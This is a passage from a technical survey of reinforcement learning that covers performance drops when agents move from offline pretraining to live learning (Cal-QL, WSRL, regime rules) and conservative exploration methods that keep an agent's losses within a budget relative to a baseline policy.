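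They distinguish unlearning, a drop in performance from which the agent may recover, from forgetting, which destroys so much of the pretraining that recovery becomes nearly impossible. When they discarded the recorded data at the start of live learning on one simulated kitchen task, the success rate of agents trained with CQL and IQL fell to almost zero and stayed there. The same algorithms worked as intended when they kept using the recorded data.

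The less recorded data the agents kept, the larger their errors on the recorded situations became. Their errors on live data stayed small throughout, so an operator who monitored only how well the agent predicted its latest rewards would have had no warning.

Besides pessimistic values, a cloning term can also cause the drop. Some agents keep this term in their objective during live learning, and it rewards them for imitating the actions in their data. *Freeze, Don't Clone* (2026) finds that this leads to collapse when the data come from live interaction alone, probably because the agent then imitates its own recent actions instead of good recorded ones. The study also tested whether the cause was outdated running averages that the training software carries over from pretraining. Resetting these averages did not restore performance in any of the six settings tested.

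### Calibrated values

Nakamoto and colleagues' remedy, Cal-QL, changes the pretraining. It sets a floor below which pessimism has no further effect. The floor is the value $V^\mu(s)$ of a reference policy $\mu$, usually whatever policy produced the recorded data. This value is easy to estimate by adding up the rewards that followed each state in the records. The penalty becomes

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[\max\big(Q(s,a),\,V^\mu(s)\big)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big)$$

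When an estimate falls below $V^\mu(s)$, the maximum no longer depends on it, so lowering it further does not reduce the penalty. In the example above, if the recorded behaviour earned 7 on average, the estimate for the familiar action stays at about 7 or higher, and an action worth 6 cannot overtake it. If the recorded behaviour earned only 4, the floor would be too low to prevent the switch.

Why the agent needs both pessimism and a floor follows from splitting its regret in one episode into two parts:

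$$V^*-V^\pi=\big(V^*-\max_a Q\big)+\big(\max_a Q-V^\pi\big)$$

Here $V^*$ is the value of the best policy and $V^\pi$ is the value of the agent's policy. The first part grows when the estimates are too low, and the floor limits it. The second part grows when the estimates are too high, and pessimism limits it.

Nakamoto and colleagues tested the method on 11 simulated tasks, including mazes, a kitchen and a robot hand. The table shows average scores out of 100 before and after live learning. It also shows average regret during live learning, where 1 is the worst possible. SAC (soft actor-critic) is a standard algorithm for live learning.

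| Method | Score before | Score after | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cal-QL | 44 | 90 | 0.22 |
| IQL | 50 | 69 | 0.38 |
| CQL | 42 | 71 | 0.41 |
| CQL, then SAC | 42 | 29 | 0.69 |
| SAC with recorded data, no pretraining | – | 23 | 0.86 |
| SAC from scratch | – | 4 | 0.96 |

Pretraining avoided much of the early loss, but a good starting score did not guarantee good live learning. IQL started highest but finished 21 points behind Cal-QL. When the task was turning a pen in the robot's hand, CQL fell from 55 to 13, while Cal-QL rose from 79 to 99. Calibration helped most when the recorded data covered only a narrow range of behaviour. In a maze with varied data, CQL's value estimates were already on about the right scale, and the two methods performed similarly.

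Calibration did less well in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL* (Su, Luo and Zhang, 2025). There, agents learned live from scratch, paused to train on records of their own experience, and then continued live. On a kitchen task, two versions using Cal-QL fell from 115 to 41 and from 142 to 25 during the second live phase, on a scale where 100 is the score of an agent that only learned live.

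Part of the difference may come from the reward design. Su and colleagues gave a reward only at the moment the robot completed a subgoal. When they instead rewarded every step according to the number of subgoals completed so far, the first version's score fell by 42% rather than 64%, and the second's rose by 10% instead of falling by 82%. However, results varied widely between runs, and both versions started from lower scores.

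### Warm-ups and new value estimates

Another approach leaves pretraining as it is and changes how live learning starts. In Zhou and colleagues' method, WSRL (warm-start reinforcement learning), the pretrained policy first acts for 5,000 steps without updates, so its performance doesn't change during this warm-up. The agent then discards the recorded data and trains on the live data with an ordinary algorithm that has no built-in pessimism. The warm-up data show what the pretrained policy actually earns, which helps correct the agent's value estimates before the policy starts to follow them.

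In three environments, agents without the warm-up learned worse or far less reliably. Starting with the same number of steps from the old records helped less. The drop still occurred, but WSRL recovered quickly, while many of the other methods never did. It also learned faster than most methods that kept the recorded data. Those data protect an agent at the start but can slow its learning later, because it keeps training on situations and behaviour it has outgrown.

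Zhou and colleagues also tested WSRL in a laboratory on a real robot arm, which had to fit a block with pegs into matching holes. After pretraining on about 17,000 recorded steps, the arm succeeded from 13 of 20 starting positions. After 11 minutes of warm-up and 7 minutes of learning, it succeeded from all 20. Another method that used the same records but no pretraining did not succeed once after 50 minutes.

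A longer warm-up can prepare a second set of value estimates. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, let the pretrained policy act unchanged for the first 25,000 of 300,000 live steps. During this time, the agent trains a new value function on both recorded and live data. It then updates its policy to favour actions that score highly on a weighted average of the old and new estimates:

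$$(1-\kappa)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a)+\kappa\,Q_{\text{new}}(s,a)$$

In the maze tasks, $\kappa$ rises from 0.1 to 0.9, so the agent relies mainly on the old values at first and on the new ones later. When the records come from random behaviour, which resembles the agent's live behaviour much less, the agent relies mainly on the new values from the start.

The method improved final performance by 30% on average over the algorithms it was added to. Both the preparation and the gradual change in weighting mattered. A new value function that started from random numbers disrupted the policy, and one trained only on live data fitted the current policy too closely to guide a changing one. In one of the two largest mazes, changing the weighting gradually gave a score of 78, compared with 59 for a fixed half-and-half weighting. Extending the warm-up beyond 25,000 steps brought no further gain.

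*ANCHOR* (2026) finds that neither a warm-up nor adjusting how often the agent updates its network reliably prevents a collapse. It proposes a penalty that at first keeps the agent's choices close to those of the pretrained policy in the situations it meets live. The penalty is based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the measure of difference used earlier for bandits. It gradually disappears, which avoids the usual problem with permanent pessimism, which makes the start safer but can lower final performance.

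### When to protect the policy and when the data

Some of these disagreements may come from differences in what the agents had worth protecting. Li and colleagues compare two numbers: the average reward per episode of the pretrained policy, and that of the runs in the recorded data. They distinguish three regimes:

- If the policy is clearly better, live learning should protect the policy, for example with a warm-up.
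- If the data are clearly better, the agent should keep training on the data. This often happens when the records come from near-experts but the task gives rewards so rarely that pretraining has failed.
- If the two are about equal, it should matter little which one the agent protects.

They tested these predictions on 21 combinations of tasks and data, each with three kinds of pretraining, for a total of 63 cases. In each case, they compared the better of two methods that protect the policy with the better of two that protect the data.

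| Before live learning | Protecting the policy worked better | No clear difference | Protecting the data worked better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy clearly better (32 cases) | 24 | 6 | 2 |
| About equal (8 cases) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Data clearly better (23 cases) | 1 | 3 | 19 |

The prediction was correct in 45 cases and the opposite of the result in 3. Always recommending that the policy be protected would have been correct in 27. The rule is little help when the two numbers are close, but the choice usually made little difference in those cases.

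The agents' value estimates help explain the pattern. In a typical case where the recorded data were better than the policy, an agent with a warm-up but no recorded data had prediction errors above 1,000 on the recorded situations within the first 100,000 steps. Where the policy was better than the data, the same method's errors peaked near 100 and its estimates stayed under control. This difference may be why some researchers find a warm-up essential and others find it unreliable.

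When the data were better, discarding the pretrained network often helped. In 13 of the 23 cases, an agent that kept the data but started again with a fresh network did better than one that kept both. This resembles the experiment in which Nikishin and colleagues gave a struggling agent's data to a new network. However, such a reset destroys the agent's initial performance, and Li and colleagues judged methods by how well the agents learned, not by how little they lost at the start. The most stable agents kept both the recorded data and the pessimism from pretraining, but they improved less. An operator who cannot tolerate a large drop may still prefer them.

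The rule takes little extra work to apply. The records already contain the average reward of the data, and a short live run of the pretrained policy, such as a warm-up, gives the other number. The agent's value estimates are a poor substitute. When Li and colleagues used them to assign the regimes, the predictions were correct in only 51% of cases and the opposite of what happened in 30%.

### How deep the drop is and how long it lasts

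Few studies report how long an agent takes to recover. The HiP3 study does so for 24 runs of its own method, three for each combination of simulated robot (two), kind of recorded data (two), and unchanged or altered task. Half the runs regained their starting score within about 12,000 live steps, eighteen within 20,000, and all within 38,000. The two-legged HalfCheetah typically needed 7,000 to 11,000 steps, and the one-legged Hopper 17,000 to 26,000.

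These times don't include the trials HiP3 runs before live learning, when it tries each of its pretrained policies once on the live task to choose the five best. With 100 policies and up to 500 steps each, the trials can take 50,000 steps, more than the longest recovery, and some of the policies may perform badly. Ranking the policies from recorded data avoids these trials, and in a test on four altered tasks it lowered the average final score only from 82 to 78.

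An agent also takes longer to break even than to regain its starting score. Suppose its score falls steadily by 10 points over 6,000 steps and climbs back steadily over the next 6,000. At step 12,000 it performs as well as the pretrained policy again, but its baseline shortfall is at its largest. The agent breaks even around step 20,500 if its score keeps rising at the same rate, or around step 43,000 if the score levels off 2 points above where it started.

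The study also compares three methods by how far the score drops from its starting value to its lowest point during live learning. MOPO+MBPO, like HiP3, trains the agent in a model learned from data. "Mixed" data come from an agent's training up to a medium level of skill.

| Robot and data | HiP3, unchanged | HiP3, altered | MOPO+MBPO, unchanged | MOPO+MBPO, altered | Cal-QL, unchanged | Cal-QL, altered |
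|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, random | 1.2 | 8.3 | 3.6 | 18.7 | 2.1 | 17.2 |
| HalfCheetah, mixed | 1.4 | 7.6 | 9.8 | 15.0 | 4.8 | 11.6 |
| Hopper, random | 12.1 | 14.6 | 1.5 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| Hopper, mixed | 16.7 | 20.4 | 23.1 | 28.5 | 2.6 | 21.5 |
| Average | 7.9 | 12.7 | 9.5 | 16.3 | 3.4 | 13.4 |

The paper calls these drops "relative" but gives no unit, so they could be points on the 100-point scale or percentages of the starting score. On the altered Hopper task with random data, HiP3's lowest score averaged 11.2, and its drop was 14.6. If that drop is in points, the agent started at about 26. If it is a percentage, the agent started at about 13 and lost less than 2 points.

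On either reading, changing the task made the drop larger in 11 of the 12 comparisons. Cal-QL had by far the smallest average drop on unchanged tasks, but its average drop on altered tasks was four times as large and slightly larger than HiP3's. With only four settings, the difference between Cal-QL and HiP3 on altered tasks is too small to show which method is better.

Agents with small drops sometimes finished with poor policies and sometimes with good ones. On the unchanged Hopper task with random data, Cal-QL dropped by 4.2 and finished with a score of 13, while HiP3 dropped by 12.1 and finished at 106. With mixed data, Cal-QL dropped by 2.6 and finished at 95, close to HiP3, which dropped by 16.7 and finished at 103. The HiP3 study suggests delaying large updates at the start of live learning, or keeping the pretrained policy as a fallback.

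Other agents take much longer to recover. Su and colleagues trained a Hopper agent with IQL on records of its own experience, then let it continue learning live. Its score fell sharply at first and recovered later. After the planned 450,000 steps it scored 102, compared with 108 at the start, a difference within the variation between runs. A second version started at 121 and finished at 120 after 400,000 steps. When the researchers extended live learning to a million steps, as earlier studies that reported gains from IQL had done, the agents finished above their starting level. An operator who stopped at 400,000 or 450,000 steps would have gone through the drop and ended up with an agent no better than the pretrained one.

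## Keeping losses within a budget set by a baseline

A pretrained agent can still lose reward when live learning begins, and an agent that starts from nothing almost certainly will. In *Conservative Bandits*, Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016) describe a fictional company that earns a little from every click on its website. Its manager suspects that other page designs would earn more, but the company needs cash and cannot afford to fall more than 10% below its present income at any time. In conservative exploration, an agent learns under this kind of limit. At every moment, its total reward must be at least a set share of what the baseline policy would have earned by then.

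### The loss budget

Write $\alpha$ for the share of the baseline's reward that the operator is willing to lose, and $\mu_0$ for the baseline's average reward per round. The rule is that for every round $t$,

$$\sum_{s=1}^{t}\mu(a_s) \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\,t$$

The loss budget is the amount by which the left side exceeds the right:

$$Z(t)=\sum_{s=1}^{t}\mu(a_s)-(1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\,t=\alpha\mu_0 t-B(t)$$

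where $B(t)$ is the baseline shortfall. The agent may therefore be behind the baseline by up to $\alpha\mu_0$ for every round so far. The rule counts average rewards, so a run of bad luck can still push actual income below the limit.

Suppose the baseline pays 0.50 and $\alpha$ is 0.05. Each round of the baseline adds 0.025 to the budget. An action the agent has never tried might pay nothing, in which case one trial would take 0.475 out. After $n$ rounds of the baseline, a first trial is safe only if

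$$0.025\,n-0.475\ge 0$$

so the agent has to wait 19 rounds. The wait is always $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ rounds, whatever the baseline pays: 9 rounds if the operator tolerates a loss of 10%, and 99 if the operator tolerates 1%.

An agent that earned 5% less than the baseline forever would still satisfy this rule, so a useful algorithm also needs a guarantee on regret.

### Conservative UCB

The algorithm that Wu and colleagues propose adds one check to the upper-confidence-bound method. In each round:

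1. The agent picks the option that ordinary UCB would take.
2. It computes the worst plausible budget after taking that option, using the lower end of every option's confidence interval.
3. If the result is zero or more, it takes the option. Otherwise it takes the baseline.

With $n(a)$ for the number of times the agent has taken option $a$, $\underline{\mu}(a)$ for the lower end of its interval, and $a'$ for the proposed option, the check is

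$$\sum_a n(a)\,\underline{\mu}(a)+\underline{\mu}(a')-(1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\,t\;\ge\;0$$

The agent re-estimates the value of all past rounds using its latest intervals. When an option turns out to be better than the agent had to assume, its earlier trials count for more and the budget grows. If all the intervals contain the true values, which happens with a probability the designer chooses, the agent never breaks the limit.

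A simpler method, BudgetFirst, takes the baseline until the budget is large enough to cover the worst regret that ordinary UCB might incur over the whole horizon, then runs UCB without further checks. If that worst regret is $R$, the baseline phase lasts about $R/(\alpha\mu_0)$ rounds. With five untried options, a 1% chance of error and the unknown constant in the regret bound set to 1, $R$ is about 6,000 over a million rounds, and the baseline phase takes up about 240,000 of them. With a horizon of 10,000 rounds, the agent would never start exploring.

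BudgetFirst therefore multiplies the worst-case regret by about $1/(\alpha\mu_0)$, which is 40 in this example. Conservative UCB only adds to it. Write $\Delta_a$ for the gap between the best option's average reward and that of option $a$, $\Delta_0$ for the baseline's gap, $K$ for the number of alternatives to the baseline, and $L$ for a factor that comes from the confidence intervals and grows at most logarithmically with the horizon $T$. Wu and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

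$$R(T)\le\sum_{a:\,\Delta_a>0}\Big(\frac{4L}{\Delta_a}+\Delta_a\Big)+\frac{2(K+1)\Delta_0}{\alpha\mu_0}+\frac{6L}{\alpha\mu_0}\sum_{a}\frac{\Delta_0}{\max\{\Delta_a,\,\Delta_0-\Delta_a\}}$$

where both sums run over the alternatives. The first sum is the regret of ordinary UCB, and the other two terms are the price of caution.

Staying within the budget adds regret through the baseline rounds, and the last one limits how many there can be. In that round the check has just failed, so the agent's total savings from baseline rounds are less than the worst plausible loss on the other options. UCB takes a bad option only about $4L/\Delta_a^2$ times before dropping it, which keeps the worst plausible loss on that option to about $6L/\Delta_a$. Summing these losses and dividing by $\alpha\mu_0$, the amount saved per baseline round, gives a limit on the number of baseline rounds. Each one adds $\Delta_0$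 to the regret, which is almost nothing if the baseline is nearly the best option.

In the worst case, regret is of the order $\sqrt{TKL}+KL/(\alpha\mu_0)$. The second term is the extra regret from staying within the budget, and it becomes negligible relative to the first over a long enough horizon. On an easier problem, this extra regret can be the larger part of the total. In the six-option example, with a baseline of 0.50, one option at 0.60 and four at 0.40, the bound is about $80L$ for ordinary regret and $720L$ for the extra regret. Both figures are upper limits.

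No algorithm can avoid a cost of this form. Wu and colleagues show that any algorithm that respects the limit on every problem has, on at least one of them, an expected regret of at least

$$\max\left\{\frac{K}{51\,\alpha\mu_0},\;\frac{\sqrt{KT}}{7.2}\right\}$$

with the constants rounded. Conservative UCB matches this apart from constants and the factor $L$. The proof uses the limit only in the final round, so checking less often would not improve the worst case. It does help in practice: in their simulations, an earlier algorithm that had to meet the limit only at the end did very well on regret, because it could explore early, but it broke the limit in the first rounds.

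The same method works if the agent has to learn the baseline's expected reward, but the constant in the last term of the bound rises from 6 to 7. If an adversary can choose the rewards, so that they follow no fixed distribution, the proven bound on the added regret rises to the order of $KL^2/(\alpha\mu_0)^2$. Whether the added regret has to be that high is an open question.

### Why the agent waits longer than it must

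Suppose an agent gives each of the five untried options in the six-option example 100 trials. Their average reward is 0.44, so each trial takes an average of 0.035 out of the budget, and about 700 rounds of the baseline would cover all 500. But the options' averages are unknown in advance. With the simplest confidence formula that Wu and colleagues give, and a 1% chance of error, an option that averages 0.60 needs 114 trials before the lower end of its interval rises above zero. All 500 trials therefore count as zero reward, and the agent has to take the baseline 9,500 times to cover them. The formula allows for noisier rewards than 0 or 1, but adjusting it for 0-or-1 rewards still leaves about 7,000 baseline rounds.

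Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, confirmed by simulation that the loose estimates cause most of the delay. The agent's regret was almost the same as ordinary UCB's when they gave it its true budget, but much higher when it used estimated budgets.

In *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016) extended the loss budget to contextual bandits in which a list of $d$ features describes each action and the reward is a weighted sum of those features. Trying one action in this setting therefore also gives information about others. Their agent keeps a set of plausible weights and checks whether it would stay within the budget under the worst weights in that set. They proved that the number of rounds in which the agent plays the baseline has an upper bound that does not grow with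 the horizon.

Garcelon and colleagues change two steps. For past rounds, their agent adds up the rewards it actually received and subtracts one allowance for luck, which does not grow with the number of features. And when the most optimistic action fails the check, the agent takes the most optimistic action that passes, where earlier methods went straight back to the baseline. The new method did better on synthetic and real problems, although its proven regret is only of the same order as before. (Checking the limit only on fixed dates also helps, because the agent can recover between checks.)

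An uncertain baseline causes another avoidable delay. In *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines*, Cheng (2026) points out that an agent counts the same uncertainty twice if it compares the worst case for the new action with the best case for the baseline. Suppose both give the same reward, somewhere between 0.40 and 0.60. With $\alpha$ at 0.05, this comparison gives $0.40-0.95\times0.60=-0.17$, and the agent rejects the action. But because the rewards are equal, the action would add at least $0.05\times0.40=0.02$ to the budget.

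Cheng addresses this by computing one interval for the difference between the action's reward and the required share of the baseline's. Cheng also re-evaluates all past choices together whenever the estimates improve, a step called refreshing. The table shows simulations of 200 rounds, each starting with 20 recorded observations of either varied actions or the baseline alone. Rewards are given relative to the baseline's.

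| Method | Baseline rounds, varied records | Reward | Baseline rounds, baseline records | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate intervals | 88.2% | 1.008 | 94.1% | 1.001 |
| Joint interval | 19.4% | 1.056 | 91.8% | 1.001 |
| Joint interval, refreshed | 0.5% | 1.061 | 12.1% | 1.019 |
| No limit | 0% | 1.061 | 0% | 1.027 |

With varied records, the limit barely reduced the refreshed agent's reward. Records of the baseline alone contain little information about other actions, so with those records the joint interval hardly helped until the agent also refreshed its estimates. No agent with a limit broke it, but the unlimited agent did in 16.4% of the runs that started from baseline records. In these simulations, the reward was a weighted sum of the features and the agent knew how noisy the reward was, so the results may be worse where neither is true.

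An operator can also grant a reserve at the start. In the first example, a reserve of 0.475 would let the agent try an unknown action in round 1 instead of round 20. A reserve matters most when the agent cannot return to the baseline. *SHPRR* (2026) studies an agent that can never take the baseline and must find the best of several options while keeping its total shortfall below a fixed amount. This agent can rebuild its budget only by finding an option that yields more reward than the baseline.

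### When actions have lasting effects

In a bandit problem, every return to the baseline adds to the budget at once. In a task with many steps, it may not, because the agent's earlier actions may have left it in a state that the baseline policy would never have reached. Suppose a shop's ordering policy earns 0.50 a day, and a learning agent lets the stock run out. The agent returns to the baseline, but the shop takes ten days to refill its shelves and earns only 0.20 a day meanwhile. With $\alpha$ at 0.05, the budget falls by 0.275 on each of those days, and the shop then needs 110 normal days to recover the loss.

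*Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) gave the first analysis of this problem. It defines the limit by comparing the expected reward of the sequence of policies the agent actually used with the expected reward of following the baseline from the start. The paper found that even stating the limit is difficult, because the other possible comparisons have flaws. Comparing long-run average rewards ignores what happens while a policy settles in. Comparing the rewards actually received is too strict, because even the best policy can fall behind through bad luck. Averaging over everything the learning algorithm might have done would be fair, but nobody can estimate that average from a single run.

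To check this limit, the agent needs a pessimistic estimate of the reward from each policy it has used. If a policy earns $g$ per step in the long run and its bias span is $h$ (the most that the starting state can add or subtract in total), its expected reward over $t$ steps lies between $gt-h$ and $gt+h$. Both $g$ and $h$ are unknown, so the agent uses the worst values consistent with its data. It must allow for a loss of up to $h$ each time it starts a new stretch with a learned policy, and it must pass the check before the stretch begins because it will follow the policy for many steps.

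The regret of the resulting algorithm, CUCRL2, grows with the square root of time, as it does without a limit on losses. But the number of steps the agent spends on the baseline can also grow with the square root of time, whereas in comparable bandit problems it stays below a fixed number. The proof assumes that every policy, however bad, eventually reaches every state, and the bound depends on how long the slowest policy takes. Garcelon and colleagues leave open whether conservative exploration without episodes requires this assumption.

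In a simulated stock-control task, the baseline earned 0.565 per step and the best policy 0.603. Over 100 runs of 70,000 steps, CUCRL2 never broke the limit. It first followed the baseline for a long time, then mixed in learned policies, and finally behaved like the ordinary algorithm. The ordinary algorithm learned faster but often broke the limit during the first 15,000 steps, especially when $\alpha$ was small.

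Episodic tasks are easier because the agent cannot carry a bad state from one episode into the next. The expected reward of an episode then has the same role as the average reward of an option in a bandit, and the number of baseline episodes grows only logarithmically.

### Losses that fall on one episode

A limit on total reward does not restrict how the losses are spread. If each episode is the treatment of one patient and $\alpha$ is 0.05, an agent that gives 19 patients the usual treatment may give the twentieth a treatment of no value. In *Uniformly Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023) criticize existing algorithms for following the baseline until they have enough budget to explore for a whole episode. They also consider a fixed baseline too low a standard, because an agent that has discovered a better treatment should no longer do much worse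 than that treatment.

One answer is to apply the limit to every episode. Li, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*, require the expected reward of each episode to stay above a threshold $\gamma$, set slightly below the baseline's. Extra reward from earlier episodes can't offset a shortfall in a later one, so the agent has to combine caution and exploration within each episode.

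Their simpler algorithm, EpsMix, makes a random choice before each episode. Suppose the baseline earns 10, the threshold is 9.5, and the agent can be confident only that its optimistic policy earns at least 4. It then follows the optimistic policy with probability $\rho$, where

$$4\rho+10(1-\rho)=9.5$$

which gives $\rho=1/12$. As the agent learns more, its lower estimate of the optimistic policy rises, and so does $\rho$. But the guarantee averages over the random choice. The one patient in 12 who gets the optimistic policy may still expect only 4.

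The other algorithm, StepMix, reduces this problem. It chooses among policies that follow the baseline for the first few steps of an episode and the optimistic policy after that. It finds the earliest switch that its lower estimate shows to be safe, then randomly switches one step earlier just often enough for the lower estimate to equal the threshold, so the choice between the baseline and the optimistic policy is random at only that one step.

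Both algorithms reach the best possible long-run rate of regret. The main part of the regret added by the constraint is proportional to $\Delta_0/\kappa^2$, where $\kappa$ is the loss the operator tolerates per episode and $\Delta_0$ is how far the baseline falls short of the best policy. The known lower bound, which applies to the looser limit on total reward, is proportional to $\Delta_0/(\kappa(\kappa+\Delta_0))$. Li and colleagues call the difference a small constant factor, but it equals $1+\Delta_0/\kappa$, which is 11 when the baseline falls short by 1 and the operator tolerates a loss of 0.1. In simulations of a very small task, with five states and three steps per episode, neither algorithm broke the limit, while an unconstrained algorithm broke it in early episodes.

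In bandits, the strictest counterpart is a limit on every round, as in *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026). If the baseline's average reward is 0.50 and $\alpha$ is 0.05, every action must have an average reward of at least 0.475. The agent could then never choose an action it knows nothing about, but it could start with actions similar to the baseline and gradually try less similar ones. If the limit applied instead to the average over a random choice of action, as in EpsMix, the agent could take the unknown action with a probability of 5%, or about one round in 20, which is as often as under the limit on total reward.

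Xu and colleagues propose a limit within each episode. At every step, the agent compares the value of the action it takes with the value of following the baseline from the same state, and adds any loss to a running total that must not exceed a budget $\eta$:

$$\sum_{\tau=1}^{t}\max\big\{V^{b}(s_\tau)-Q^{b}(s_\tau,a_\tau),\,0\big\}\le\eta$$

Here $V^b$ is the value of following the baseline, and $Q^b$ is the value of taking the chosen action and then following the baseline. Because of the maximum, a good action later in the episode cannot make up for a bad one. The agent also improves the baseline after every episode by replacing it with the best policy that its data support under pessimistic assumptions.

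In the proposed method, the agent meets this limit by exploring until the budget runs out, then following the baseline. It remembers the state in which it stopped exploring. In the next episode, it follows the baseline until it reaches that state again, then resumes exploring. Over several episodes, the exploring parts join up into the equivalent of one fully exploratory episode. If the agent instead explored from the start of every episode, the budget would run out before it could explore states that come late in an episode.

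The method relies on two strong assumptions. Every policy must reach every state within half an episode on average, and no single action may lose more than half the budget. The second assumption excludes any task in which one mistake is disastrous. The stricter limit can also multiply regret many times over. Xu and colleagues describe this increase as a constant factor, and it does not grow with time, but in their bound it is roughly proportional to $H^2\sqrt{S}/\eta$, where $H$ is the length of an episode and $S$ is the number of states.

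Their simulations were more encouraging. On a sepsis treatment task built from hospital records, the method learned about as fast as algorithms that don't enforce the limit. It still broke the limit sometimes, but far less often than they did. On a simulated HIV treatment task, the method's best result over 1,000 episodes was between 3.72 and 3.84 million, depending on the budget, compared with 3.82 million for an epsilon-greedy agent.

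### When the agent learns only from comparisons

Many systems learn from people's choices between two options, because people find it easier to choose one than to score each. Developers also use such comparisons to train language models. A dueling bandit is an agent that shows two items per round and learns only which one the user preferred. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, October 2026) adapts the loss budget to this setting.

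They assume that each item has a hidden utility $f$, and that a user prefers item $x$ to item $y$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(f(x)-f(y))}}$$

The agent can learn only the differences in utility between items, not their absolute utilities, so "95% of the baseline's utility" has no meaning. Deb and colleagues instead score each item by its probability of beating the best available item, which gives the best item a score of one half. Only the better of the two items counts in each round, and the total of these scores must stay above $1-\alpha$ times the baseline's total.

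Falling back raises a new problem. The obvious way to play safe is to show the baseline against itself, but the user's choice is then a fair coin flip and the agent learns nothing. Since only the better item counts, however, any pair that includes the baseline is safe. The agent can therefore choose the second item for what it will learn. For utilities that are weighted sums of an item's features, the algorithm works as follows:

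1. The agent discards every item that is clearly worse than another.
2. From the rest, it picks the two items whose difference in utility is most uncertain, and computes $c$, an upper limit on how far their average utility falls below the best item's.
3. The better of the two must score at least $\tfrac12-\tfrac{c}{4}$. If the budget stays at zero or above after the agent adds this and subtracts the required share of the baseline's score, it shows the pair.
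4. Otherwise, it shows the baseline with the remaining item whose difference from the baseline is most uncertain.

Suppose the baseline scores 0.40, $\alpha$ is 0.05 and $c$ is 1. The limit requires 0.38, but the pair may score only 0.25, so it could fall 0.13 short. Each fallback round adds 0.02 to the budget, so the agent would need seven of them if it learned nothing from them. But the agent also learns about the items in each fallback round, which can lower $c$ and shorten the wait. The fallback pair is always at least half as uncertain as the pair it replaces, so the number of fallback rounds stays below a ceiling that does not depend on the horizon, and the limit again only adds a term to the regret. If the agent used the budget check of Kazerouni and colleagues unchanged, its regret could grow in proportion to time, because comparisons would never determine the overall level of utility.

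In simulations with 50 items, 10 features and 10,000 rounds, the cautious agent had 1.39 times the regret of an unconstrained agent using the same method. An agent that always chose the baseline had 3.5 times the regret of the cautious one. The unconstrained agent's total score fell to 84% of the baseline's and stayed below the required 95% for about the first 100 rounds, but the cautious agent's score never fell below 99%. A second algorithm, for utilities of any form, had 2.69 times the regret of its unconstrained counterpart in a test with a limit of 98%.

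Deb and colleagues report that neither cautious algorithm violated the limit in any setting. However, they narrowed the confidence intervals to a small fraction of the width that the proof requires, so the guarantee does not cover the agents they tested. They also measured violations on the average of 50 runs, so they could have missed a violation in a single run. The limit applies only to the better item in each pair, so a user can still see one poor option beside the baseline.

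### A shortfall that grows only logarithmically

A limit set as a share of the baseline's reward allows a larger total shortfall as time passes. With a baseline of 0.50 and $\alpha$ at 0.05, the agent may fall 25 behind after 1,000 rounds and 25,000 behind after a million. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, October 2026) limits the expected shortfall to an amount that grows only with the logarithm of time. Its agent picks a combination of parts, such as the roads that make up a route, and sees the result for each part. An ordinary bandit is the special case with one part per choice.

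The algorithm, DUET, runs a learner beside the baseline and follows the learner with probability $w$, at first one half. It also sets an allowance $R$ for the learner's estimated regret. Two tests adjust these numbers:

- If the learner's estimated regret exceeds $R$, DUET doubles $R$, lowers $w$ and restarts the learner.
- If the baseline's estimated regret exceeds $4R$ while the learner's is still within $R$, DUET doubles $w$ and restarts the learner.

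Gains made before each increase in $w$ offset the losses that may follow. When the second test succeeds, the learner is ahead of the baseline by more than $3R$. The agent followed the learner only part of the time, so it has gained more than $3wR$. In the next period, $wR$ doubles, and the agent can lose at most twice this new value. For example, if $wR$ is 1, 2 and then 4 in successive periods, the agent gains more than 3 and 6 in the first two and loses at most 8 in the third. With rewards between 0 and 1, the agent can lose at most 2 before $R$ next doubles, and the number of doublings grows only with the logarithm of time. These calculations use estimated rewards, but the estimates are correct on average, so the result holds for expected rewards.

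The proof holds however rewards arise, as long as they don't depend on the agent's random draw in the current round. Regret against the best fixed choice still grows only slightly faster than the square root of time, and far more slowly if rewards follow a fixed distribution with one best choice. Earlier methods kept the shortfall below a constant, but they required the horizon in advance, along with either the result of every option in each round or a baseline that takes each possible action some of the time.

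DUET's protection is weaker than Conservative UCB's in that it limits only the average loss over many possible runs, so a single run can lose more. It also requires a baseline that uses every part with some minimum probability. Hu and colleagues show that without this condition, an agent with a logarithmic shortfall may have to give up almost all of the possible improvement.

A baseline that always takes the same option does not qualify. In the six-option example, the operator could use one that takes the known option half the time and each of the others 10% of the time, but it would earn 0.47 per round instead of 0.50. DUET's guarantee allows a shortfall of 36 against this baseline after 1,000 rounds and 56 after a million. The baseline's own exploration already loses 30 against the known option in the first 1,000 rounds, so the agent could by then be 66 behind what the operator was earning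 before, compared with 25 under the 5% limit. DUET offers better protection only over longer periods.

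## Testing a new policy before it replaces the old one

A loss budget lets an agent try uncertain actions whenever the worst-case loss fits within the budget. An operator can also protect baseline performance by running the old policy until there is evidence that a particular new policy is good enough to replace it. This evidence can come from records like those that agents pretrain on. Off-policy evaluation uses data from one policy to estimate how a new policy would perform without running it.

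### Estimating a policy without running it

Suppose the old policy picks option A 90% of the time and option B 10% of the time, and a new policy would pick B 90% of the time. The records contain too few Bs to represent the new policy. Importance weighting corrects for this by multiplying each recorded reward by

$$w(a)=\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a)}$$

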